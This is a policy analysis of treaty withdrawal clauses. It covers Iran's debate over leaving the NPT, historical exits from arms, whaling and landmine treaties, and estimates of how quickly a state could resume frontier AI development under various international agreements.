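Most of the penalties proposed for leaving the NPT would not compensate anyone. Sanctions hurt the departing state, but they do not compensate its neighbours for the danger they face, and they often hurt the countries that impose them. Harsh penalties for leaving can also push a determined state to cheat instead, so they need to be accompanied by better inspections, and Ford recommends both.

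### Iran's unused right to leave

Iran has remained in the NPT through two wars. Inspectors have not returned to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending that war, which allowed sixty days for talks on a final agreement. That period ended on 17 August, and a month later the fate of the talks was still unclear, according to *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (Xinhua, 2026).

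In September the deputy Hossein Ali Haji Deligani submitted an urgent proposal to leave the NPT, arguing that after two rounds of attacks membership brought Iran only harm, according to the news outlet Veto (فيتو). On 28 October the chair of parliament's national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, said the legal preparations were complete if the country had the will to act, the Chinese news site ifeng reported.

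On 23 November, Azizi said deputies could pass the law as an emergency measure but needed a decision from the country's top leadership, the Israeli news site NEWSru reported. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said the ministry had received no decision to leave and that Iran remained bound by the treaty, according to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az.

The deputy Ardestani warned against leaving the treaty before Iran has a weapon. That warning is more convincing the longer Iran would need to build one. Suppose sanctions and raids cost a departing state 10 units a year until it has a working weapon, and it discounts future costs at 5 per cent a year. Leaving first would cost it 28 units if it needs three years to build the weapon, but less than 1 if it needs a month.

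The bombing has probably lengthened the time Iran would need to rebuild, but outsiders cannot judge how long it would take because they cannot verify what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA's estimate of 440.9 kilograms dates from 13 June 2025, and the agency cannot establish the stockpile's current size or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

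Other deputies draw the opposite conclusion from the attacks. One of them, Qashqavi, questioned whether the treaty was still relevant after the strikes on Iran's facilities, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). If Iran's enemies will attack it whether or not it is a member, the risk of attack gives it little reason to stay.

Iran might not gain much by leaving either. It already keeps inspectors away from the bombed sites while still a member, although the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, calls access a legal obligation in Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Withdrawal would mainly give Iran a legal basis for refusing them.

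Iran's leaders may also not want a weapon. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, told Al Jazeera in September that the country was still committed to the late Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's religious ban on developing one. He added that nobody knew what would happen in the future, and that uncertainty is a reason a government might keep the option without using it.

### What the threat to leave earns

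According to Xinhua, Rezaei said that Iran's decision would depend on American behaviour. In the same interview he listed Iran's conditions for ending the war, including an end to hostilities on all fronts, the release of frozen Iranian assets and the lifting of a naval blockade. A state can use its right to leave as a bargaining tool in this way only while it remains a member.

Huysmans and Crombez argue that a member that benefits greatly from a union will pay a dissatisfied partner to stay, and will have to pay more if that partner can leave at little cost. A higher exit cost therefore weakens the partner's threat to leave, even if no member ever does.

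North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal helped lead to talks that ended with a promise of reactors and fuel oil, though its ability to make plutonium must have contributed much to that result. Iran has gained less from its threats to withdraw. Evans traces many of them to the period after May 2018, when the United States left the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme and reimposed sanctions. In January 2020 Iran said it would quit the NPT if the remaining parties to that agreement referred its case to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions through the Council in 2025, but Iran stayed in the treaty.

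The 2026 bill had produced no visible concession by late November. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to readmit inspectors, Murphy reported. The threat may have prevented something harsher, but outsiders cannot know whether it did.

When asked in October whether the ministry meant to use the bill as leverage against the IAEA, Baghaei said the debate was very serious, according to Sputnik Iran. Other governments have reason to doubt a threat that Iran has repeated since 2018 without carrying it out, but also to be cautious, because Iran made the earlier threats before anyone had bombed its nuclear sites.

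### Benefits at signing and benefits over time

A government deciding whether to leave a treaty compares what it will receive from now on if it stays with what it will receive if it leaves. Benefits it has already received and can keep do not affect the decision, because it has them either way. Future benefits that it would lose by leaving are a reason to stay.

In the worked example, payments of 2 a year added 40 to the cost of leaving. A single payment of 40 at signing would have added nothing, unless the departing state had to repay it and someone could enforce the repayment. Clauses requiring the return of nuclear equipment work the same way.

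Payment over time protects the other members but leaves the recipient with the risk that the payer will stop. This happened to Iran when the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, and Schmidt recounts that Iran's president said the American withdrawal had destroyed mutual trust. If a state sees a 10 per cent chance each year that the payments will end for good, 2 a year is worth only about 13 to it. The payer would have to pay 6 a year to restore the value to 40. The same doubt reduces the exit cost, since a state will give up payments more readily if it expects to lose them anyway.

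What a state loses by leaving also depends on the kind of benefits it received. Suppliers and trading partners can cut off fuel deliveries and access to foreign markets, but the state keeps its reactors and training, which can shorten the time it needs to build a weapon. Offering nuclear technology may therefore make a treaty attractive to join but easier to leave years later.

Sanctions relief is another benefit that other governments can provide over time, but they can threaten to withdraw it only if they have granted it. Joyner observes that a country that sees few benefits in NPT membership has little to lose by leaving. If governments have already imposed their heaviest sanctions on a member for breaking the treaty, they have fewer left to deter it from leaving. They could give Iran more to lose by leaving, without further threats, if they offered relief that lasted only as long as Iran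 stayed in the treaty and admitted inspectors.

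## How soon have other states resumed what they renounced?

North Korea is a poor guide to how fast a law-abiding member could start again, because inspectors had found it in breach ten years before it left. Other states have left treaties lawfully and then done, or prepared to do, what those treaties forbade. Two dates matter in each case: when the state first did something the treaty would have prohibited, such as testing a missile or starting construction, and when it had something it could use, which was often years later.

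### Japan's battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States had. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty and a supplementary one signed in London in 1930 stopped nearly all battleship building until the end of 1936. A member could leave the Washington treaty on two years' notice, but not before 31 December 1936.

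Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time to leave the treaty at the earliest date allowed. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* explained that Japan wanted to end the system of ratios. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, expressed American regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Time wrote that all the world had long expected the notice.

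The treaty restricted building ships but not designing them. Japan's naval staff asked for designs for a giant battleship in October 1934, two months before Japan gave notice of withdrawal. The designers worked throughout the notice period and finished in March 1937. The navy yard at Kure laid the keel of the *Yamato* that November, ten months after the treaty ended. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the treaty limit, and entered service in December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice. A somewhat longer notice period would probably have delayed the ship very little, because the design was not ready when the treaty ended.

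Other governments did not punish Japan for leaving the treaty. American delegates at the London naval talks advised against doing so in a State Department telegram, because Japan had a legal right to leave. Japan instead faced more warship building by its rivals. The Spectator's *The Denounced Treaty* (1935) predicted that the United States would build up to the full treaty limit during the notice period, but Congress had already authorised that in March 1934, so Japan's notice can account for only part of the American programme. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty ended and ten months before Japan began the *Yamato*.

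### American missile defences

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. It also banned the development and testing of such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. According to Boese's *Missile Defense Post-ABM Treaty*, the negotiators did not restrict research because neither side could check what the other did indoors. The treaty also allowed both sides to build defences against shorter-range missiles.

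President Bush gave six months' notice of US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001. The diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and ballistic missiles. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002 (White House, *Statement by the President*, 2002). Two days later, according to Boese's *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (2002), officials broke ground for interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, where preparatory work had begun in 2001.

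The first interceptor went into its silo on 22 July 2004. The Missile Defense Agency (2004) cautioned that this did not make the system operational, and the National Guard, whose soldiers run the site, says it became operational in September 2004. The United States therefore started building two days after leaving the treaty and took 27 months to have any defence. Even the September date is generous, since the Pentagon's head of testing had reported in early 2003 that the system had yet to show significant operational capability.

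The treaty may not have been holding the project back. A Pentagon spokesman told VOA that construction at Fort Greely had to wait for the formal exit. But Boese notes that the site would have been legal if its only purpose was testing, although State Department officials were unsure whether Russia would have to approve it. Daryl Kimball, a critic of the withdrawal, argued in the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control Experts Fault U.S. Withdrawal From ABM Treaty* that tests could have gone on for several more years without breaching the treaty. The rocket that carries the interceptor was a more serious obstacle. The Pentagon had planned to have it by early 2001, but by mid-2003 it had not chosen a model or flown one.

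The treaty had delayed other technologies much more. The Southeast Missourian's *Work on missile defense silos will begin June 14* reports that Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the missile defence programme, said the military had avoided some of them for years and was now "retracing those steps". In the first year after the exit, the Pentagon let sensors from ships and other systems observe two interception tests, but did not use their data to guide the interceptor. It hoped to put a few armed test satellites in orbit in 2008 at the earliest, six years after the exit. The lag was therefore short for the ground-based system, which the treaty had let engineers develop, and long for weapons in space.

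The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty seemed to have little effect at first. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty on nuclear forces that had never entered into force. A year later Boese knew of no country that had started or enlarged a weapons build-up in response, but warned that one might take time to appear. In March 2018 President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. Russia might have built some of them anyway, so the effect of the withdrawal is still disputed.

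### Intermediate-range missiles

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. They could keep missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft.

The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with its 9M729 cruise missile, which Russia denied. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its own obligations and started the six-month notice period for withdrawal, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019). It left the treaty on 2 August, and on 18 August the Pentagon fired a cruise missile more than 500 kilometres from a ground launcher on a Californian island.

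The United States began preparing well before it gave notice. Congress ordered a programme for a new ground-launched cruise missile in the fiscal 2018 defence act, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty* (2019) dates the first research to 2017 and describes it as compliant with the treaty. In March 2019 the Pentagon said it was starting to make components, work that it conceded would have been inconsistent with the treaty before the suspension. Officials also said that month that they would test a missile once the treaty lapsed, according to DW's *US tests first cruise missile after treaty pullout*.

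The missile was a Tomahawk fired from a Mk 41 launcher (Dahlgren, 2019, *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test*). The US Navy had used both for decades. The sixteen-day gap therefore reflects how much of the forbidden weapon the treaty had allowed at sea.

Fielding a usable force took longer. Esper told reporters he would prefer to place missiles in Asia within months but expected it to take longer (Ali, 2019, *U.S. Defense Secretary says he favors placing missiles in Asia*). The US Army received its first battery of the Typhon launcher, which also fires Tomahawks, in December 2022 and sent one to the Philippines in April 2024.

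A state that depends on its allies' territory to host missiles of this range has to win back their consent as well as rebuild its weapons. In 2024 the United States and Germany announced that American launchers would come to Germany from 2026. Höller's *German defense minister laments long-range strike 'gap' caused by planned US drawdown* (2026) reported that by May 2026 neither an American deployment nor a German purchase was working out. In June, ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) cited a report that Pentagon officials feared provoking Russia.

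After the treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles unless the United States did. It first fired one, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024 and dropped its promise in August 2025, citing American plans to deploy missiles in Germany, according to the Associated Press' *Russia will no longer abide by self-imposed moratorium on intermediate-range missiles* (2025). Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, describes the Oreshnik as probably the first two stages of an intercontinental missile with a different payload. The treaty did not cover intercontinental missiles, so Russia had a legal programme to draw on.

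Lewis and colleagues used satellite images to identify a likely base in Belarus, five kilometres from the Russian border. Ukrainian military intelligence reported an Oreshnik brigade in the country in September 2026 (Terajima, 2026, *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*). The deployment of these missiles is one harm of the American exit, but perhaps a small one, because if Russia was already breaking the treaty, it might have deployed something similar even if the United States had stayed.

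### Japan's whalers

The International Whaling Commission has set commercial catch limits of zero since the mid-1980s. Japan stopped commercial whaling in 1988 but went on killing hundreds of whales a year under an exemption for scientific research, and sold the meat. This kept its ships, crews and processing plants working.

A member of the International Whaling Commission can leave its founding treaty on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January. Japan gave notice on 26 December 2018 and left on 30 June 2019. Its whalers sailed the next morning and landed their first catch that day. The government allowed them 227 whales for the rest of the year.

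After Japan left the whaling convention, it could lawfully hunt whales commercially in its own waters, and its commercial fleet stayed there. It gave up its Antarctic hunt because the research exemption that covered it applied only to members. Foreign governments had objected most to the Antarctic hunt, which killed 333 minke whales in its last season.

### Landmines on Russia's borders

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, production and storage of anti-personnel mines, and requires members to destroy their stocks. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over.

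Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they would withdraw from the Ottawa Treaty, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, all because of the threat from Russia. Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Poland's was the last, on 20 February 2026 (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026).

Finnish and Lithuanian officials said in July 2025 that they expected production of the mines to begin in 2026. In late November 2026, Poland and Finland were planning to make millions of them, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Estonia's defence minister said early in 2025 that his country had no plans to develop, store or use them. Estonia seems to have left the treaty mainly so that it could do so later if it chose.

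The rule on armed conflict helps to explain the timing. Ukraine needed to leave after Russia had invaded, when it could no longer do so lawfully. Ukraine says it has suspended the convention for the duration of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the text does not allow this, Global Rift reports. Ukraine's neighbours left while they were at peace. The clause was meant to keep mines out of wars, but it gave states that feared a war a reason to leave early.

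The five withdrawing states have so far faced more criticism than penalties. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists new production and acquisition of mines among the causes of at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest total since 2020. New mines made by the five can hardly have added to that figure, since the first three withdrawals took effect four days before the end of the year. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria.

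### Notice and rebuilding compared

| Exit | Notice given | Exit took effect | In place before exit | Forbidden activity resumed | Usable result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, battleships | 29 Dec 1934 | 31 Dec 1936 | Shipyards, unfinished design | Nov 1937 | Dec 1941 | Rivals free to build too |
| United States, ABM | 13 Dec 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Interceptor under test, site preparation | 15 June 2002 | Sept 2004 | Unclear, perhaps new Russian weapons |
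| United States, INF | 2 Feb 2019 | 2 Aug 2019 | Naval missile and launcher | 18 Aug 2019 | Dec 2022 | Fewer restraints on Russia |
| Japan, whaling | 26 Dec 2018 | 30 June 2019 | Working research fleet | 1 July 2019 | 1 July 2019 | Antarctic hunt |
| Baltic states, landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 Dec 2025 | Old stocks destroyed | Lithuania planned production from 2026 | Unconfirmed | Criticism |
| Finland, landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 Jan 2026 | Old stocks destroyed | Mass production planned, Nov 2026 | Unconfirmed | Criticism |
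| Poland, landmines | 20 Aug 2025 | 20 Feb 2026 | Old stocks destroyed | Mass production planned, Nov 2026 | Unconfirmed | Criticism |

In three of these cases the state resumed the forbidden activity within about two weeks of leaving, and each time the treaty had allowed very similar activity to continue. Japan had its research whaling fleet, and the United States had a naval cruise missile and an interceptor under test. States took longer when the treaty had stopped the work. Japan began a battleship ten months after its exit, following a pause of about fifteen years. Poland was still only planning to mass-produce anti-personnel mines nine months after it left, although they are one of the simplest weapons an army uses.

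These first steps can mislead, because a government can choose something quick and visible. The Pentagon could fire an old missile from a new place, but the army still had no missile battery. Japan's whalers needed about 6 months from notice to a usable result, while American missile defence took 33 months, ground-launched missiles 46 and the *Yamato* 84. The notice period accounts for all of the whalers' wait, but for only 18, 13 and 29 per cent of the other three, respectively.

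Another six months of notice would have kept the whalers in port for that long. It would have delayed American missile defence much less, because engineers could have kept developing the unfinished rocket in the meantime. Negotiators who want to delay a return to a renounced programme therefore have to consider what the treaty lets members do while they belong to it.

### Keeping a nuclear option on purpose

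Some governments deliberately keep their rebuilding time short. A state has nuclear latency if it could build a nuclear weapon but has not done so. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite calls the deliberate use of this ability nuclear hedging. A hedging state keeps, or appears to keep, a workable option to acquire nuclear weapons through its own technical capacity within several weeks to a few years. Levite observes that a state can hedge while moving towards a bomb or while giving up a programme it may want to restart.

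Levite considers Japan the most prominent example. Japan belongs to the NPT and accepts inspections. It owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it in Britain and France, which it says is for reactor fuel. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. The stockpile would spare Japan one of the slowest steps in making a weapon, though it does not prove that Japan's leaders want the option to build one.

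The earlier formula gives an estimate of the value of such a head start. In the worked example, the slow state needed three years to rebuild, and its option was worth 49. If it had kept enough capacity to rebuild in six months, the option would be worth 70, assuming three months' notice and that the state could rebuild during the notice period. Lengthening the notice to twelve months, which made no difference when rebuilding took three years, would now reduce the option's value by about 5.

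The option may also bring benefits while the state is still a member. In *Influence without Arms* (2024), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann presents statistical and historical evidence that latency helps states deter attack and gives them more influence. An opponent has to consider that pressing such a state too hard could lead it to build a bomb. The formula values the option only on the day the state needs the programme, so it omits these earlier benefits. A government might therefore pay to keep enrichment plants running even if it never expected to leave the NPT.

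Fuhrmann also finds that latency can cause conflict and arms races. A rival that cannot tell a hedge from the start of a weapons programme may attack before the state can build a bomb, as happened to Iran's nuclear facilities. A shorter rebuilding time can therefore raise the hazard, μ, which would cancel some of the gain from 49 to 70 in a state with frightened neighbours. Japan has an American security guarantee and no recent history of hidden nuclear work, which may be why its far larger stock of material has caused less alarm than Iran's.

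### Ready states leave first

The lags in the table come from states that chose when to leave, and states tend to leave when they are ready. Japan's navy had commissioned a design before its diplomats gave notice, the Pentagon had already done two years of missile research, and the whalers had never stopped. A state that had dismantled its programme would have had less reason to leave, so it would be less likely to appear in the table.

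An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a treaty has twenty members. Ten could rebuild in six months, and the other ten would need five years. Four of the faster states and one of the slower ones leave. The average rebuilding time is about 17 months for the five that left and 33 months for all twenty members. Someone who studied only the exits would underestimate the average member's rebuilding time by almost half.

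If a state worked in secret before its exit, as North Korea may have done, its lag would also look shorter than it was. An unprepared state should expect to wait longer than these dates suggest, whatever its treaty's notice period.

However, a government that expected an invasion might resume faster than these states did, because it could spend more, accept cruder weapons and skip tests. None of these states was fighting for its survival when it left its treaty. The United States already had missiles at sea and in the air that could serve many of the same purposes, and Poland and Finland had time to place orders through normal procurement. The dates are therefore better evidence of how long resumption takes in peacetime than of how quickly a state under threat could do it.

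## How fast could a state resume frontier AI development?

No state has yet left a binding agreement to limit frontier AI, so there is no timeline to compare with those of the *Yamato* or the whaling fleet. Estimates of the rebuilding time are therefore based on how fast companies build data centres today and on scenarios in which a deal collapses. They range from a few days to several years, depending mainly on what the agreement lets a member keep.

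### The parts of a frontier programme

Large data centres are among the slowest parts of a frontier AI programme to replace. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images to track their construction. Builders at the sites it follows need between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The low figure is a projection by the AI company xAI for its Colossus 2 site in Tennessee. Smaller facilities can be quicker. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about four months as the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far.

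A state that kept its buildings but lost its chips would have a shorter wait. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, the time workers typically need to fit out the interior, install the racks of chips and connect them.

Getting power to a data centre can take longer than building it. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the shell of an American data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build in most places, while the average wait for power is four years. Some developers use natural gas plants, which can be built fairly quickly, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A state resuming after a pause would avoid the wait at any site that had kept its grid connection or generators.

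The time needed to get chips depends on how many a state wants and whether anyone will sell them. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that a developer could rent a small number almost at once but would need about half a year to buy up to $1 billion worth. Larger purchases would require new data centres and eventually new chip factories.

The rest of the programme is software and people. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. The weights, training code and data are all computer files, so they survive a pause as long as someone keeps a copy, though engineers may have to adapt old code to newer chips. A treaty could require members to delete the files, but inspectors would struggle to prove that no copy remained.

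Skills would fade if the work stopped for years. Engineers who have managed the largest training runs know a good deal that nobody has written down, and many would take other jobs. There is little evidence on how quickly a laboratory could rebuild such a team. Stored models could do part of the work, but probably not all. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's jobs and concluded that the models could not yet automate the organisation.

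Researchers may keep finding better algorithms during a pause, even when nobody is allowed to use them in a large training run. Any state that leaves the treaty can then use whatever they have published.

### Three kinds of restraint

If an agreement capped the compute of each training run but let data centres keep serving customers, a state that withdrew could move some of its chips from customer work to a larger run. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investors' newsletter from Ambition Capital, reports that xAI once went from installing racks to training in 19 days. Machines already running should take less time, so a restart within days or weeks is plausible.

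The engineers would also be in practice, because they would have kept training models below the cap on compute. Japan's research whaling kept its crews in practice in the same way. Finke points out that such a cap would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained below it. Almost all the delay before the state could start a larger training run would come from the notice period. The run itself could then last for months, during which the state's customers would have fewer chips to use.

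A second kind of agreement freezes research and lets chip production continue. The teams would be out of practice or gone, so a restart might take months instead of weeks, although that is a guess. The hardware, however, would be far better. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site at the end of a three-year freeze would have about 35 times the capacity of the largest at the start. Companies might well buy fewer chips if they could not use them for research, so the real figure could be much lower.

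The third kind removes or destroys chips. If the chips went into storage and the buildings stayed ready, Epoch AI's 150 days is a fair estimate for reinstalling the chips. If the state had to buy new chips first, it would need about eleven months, provided somebody would sell to it. Destroying the chip factories as well would add years. Epoch AI estimated that a major upgrade of an existing factory takes two years, and replacing a destroyed one would presumably take longer.

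| What the agreement does | What the state still has | Time until training can restart |
|---|---|---|
| Caps training runs | Working data centres, practised staff | Days or weeks |
| Freezes research, allows chip production | A growing stock of chips, fading skills | Weeks or months |
| Puts chips in storage | Powered buildings, chips | About 5 months |
| Destroys chips | Powered buildings | About 11 months |
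| Destroys chips and data centres | Chip factories | 1 to 3.6 years for a gigawatt site |
| Destroys chips and chip factories | Powered buildings at most | About 3 years or more |

These times would differ between countries. Chinese developers have less access to foreign chips, and China's own output depends on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that the American chip designer Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available in 2026 as its Chinese rival Huawei, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. An order to destroy chips would therefore probably set China back for longer than the United States. American companies, however, depend on factories in Taiwan for many of their most advanced chips.

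### The "dry tinder" argument

Some proposals would let a state's capacity to resume frontier development grow for a decade or more. The best known is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published in 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would take joint control of the AI chip supply and put nearly all the chips in data centres that both could inspect. They would then raise the permitted level of AI capability together, and pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human experts.

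Plan A is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the plan could make such an explosion much faster if the deal broke down. His reason is that the plan restrains software from about 2030 but lets the stock of compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

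The calculation uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, after compute had grown a hundredfold, an explosion would run about 25 times faster (5 × 5). By 2040 compute would have grown ten-thousandfold, and an explosion would run about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

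Both inputs are uncertain, and the first looks high by present standards. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate for three years, it would be about 16 times larger, and by the same rule the explosion would be about 7 times faster. A year of progress would still take less than two months.

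Software advances would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies could study new algorithms but would have to publish them, and a joint body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A state that broke away could use all the banned algorithms at once. Davidson adds that more countries and companies would gain enough compute and software to start an intelligence explosion, so more parties might break the deal.

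For a member of such an agreement, the retained option can gain value while the pause lasts. A state that mothballs a reactor pays for upkeep and loses specialists to retirement, but a member of Plan A would accumulate chips and unused methods. In the earlier worked example, doubling the value of the programme raised the fast state's option from 52 to 129, because the costs of leaving and rebuilding stayed the same. The temptation to leave would therefore be greater in the tenth year than in the first. Delay would also set a state back further. If progress after a breakdown ran 25 times faster, a month's wait would mean losing about two years of progress at the old speed.

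The AI Futures Project accepts that this is a problem. Its main proposal is for each country to build its new data centres where the other could destroy them if the deal failed, which would lengthen the rebuilding time from weeks to years. It wants more compute for two reasons. With spare chips, developers can use less efficient models that are easier to oversee, such as those that reason in readable text. Governments can also count and guard chips, whereas algorithms leak to hidden projects, so relying on better algorithms instead would help those projects advance too.

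Davidson agrees that compute makes safer progress possible while the deal holds, but doubts that governments would carry out the destruction. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, and both would have to give up chip factories and robots that by then made up most of the economy. Governments might hesitate over such losses, and even a few days could be too long. Davidson leans towards the reverse arrangement, which stops the growth of hardware and lets software advance slowly. Governments could later switch from this arrangement to Plan A by adding chips, but switching the other way would mean destroying chips, which few would want to do.

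Davidson's criticism of the threat is persuasive, and the AI Futures Project's reply is weakest on this point. The criticism does not settle whether Plan A is worth trying, and Davidson remains sympathetic to the plan overall. Making an uncontrolled intelligence explosion faster adds little danger if it would almost certainly have been fatal anyway, but the deal could create a new risk if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion.

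### How soon could a rival overtake?

A country that builds a nuclear weapon three years after its neighbour still gets a deterrent. A frontier AI programme might be worth much less after the same delay, because much of its value could lie in being ahead, and a leader might use its systems to build better ones sooner. The hazard μ, the yearly rate at which the opportunity closes, may therefore be far higher for AI than for nuclear weapons.

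The gap between American and Chinese models gives a rough idea of how long a state could pause development before a rival caught up. According to Epoch AI, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

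In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had erased most of the American lead. But in tests by the British and American testing institutes, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

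Other estimates use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many of the best are Chinese, so they show roughly how far Chinese developers lag. Epoch AI finds that, in general ability, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity, the British institute measured a lag of four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (Import AI, 2026). By October, Mantell and Stewart put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned more broadly in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

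China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. That can be consistent with a lag of several months. On Epoch AI's capability index, where the leading model scored 174 in November, the four-month lag of open-weight models amounted to 8 points, or less than 5 per cent.

If the United States stopped work with a seven-month lead and China continued at its usual pace, China would catch up in about seven months. If that is the average time until the opportunity closes, μ is 12/7, or about 1.7 a year, compared with 1 for the fast technology in the worked example and 0.05 for the slow one. Under the earlier formula, the option would then become worthless after a delay of about nine months instead of sixteen. A four-month lead would raise μ to 3.

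These figures are probably too high, because a rival that has only caught up has not yet gained an advantage. Even a Chinese lead of a few months might not be decisive, since American companies have led since at least 2023 without gaining a decisive advantage over China.

Catching up is easier than overtaking, because a follower can learn from the leader's published work and products. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and closes part of the gap each month through this diffusion, until it takes the lead and the diffusion stops. A state that resumed late would also benefit, since it could copy what its rival had done in the meantime.

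China also has much less computing power to help it pull ahead. The United States has received about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centres, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and projects 141,000 in early 2028. A secret project would have even less. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a country hiding 1.5 per cent of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

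The hazard therefore depends on a judgement about what a lead is worth, and experts disagree about that more than about the number of months. If a rival that caught up had only a one-in-four chance of gaining a decisive advantage, μ would fall from 1.7 to about 0.4, and the option would keep some value for almost three years. A state with idle data centres could then wait several months before resuming and still be in time. A state that had lost its chips and the factories that make them would still probably be too late.

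## What changes when the rival can leave too?

A government that asks for an easy exit from a treaty gives its rival the same exit. The valuation so far covers only what a withdrawal clause is worth to a state that may want to leave. But the rival may leave first, and the state would then want a long notice period.

### The same clause for both sides

Two states with the fast technology of the worked example can each rebuild in a month, and the treaty allows them to do so during the notice period. If one of them comes to need its programme, its option is worth 52 with three months' notice and 10 with twelve, so the longer notice reduces the option's value by 42.

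Now suppose its rival leaves instead, and the state that stays loses 60 if the rival's programme is working before the remaining state can respond. In the example, the hazard, μ, is 1, so the remaining state has a 22 per cent chance of responding within three months and a 63 per cent chance within twelve. Its expected loss is 47 with three months' notice and 22 with twelve, so the longer notice reduces that loss by 25.

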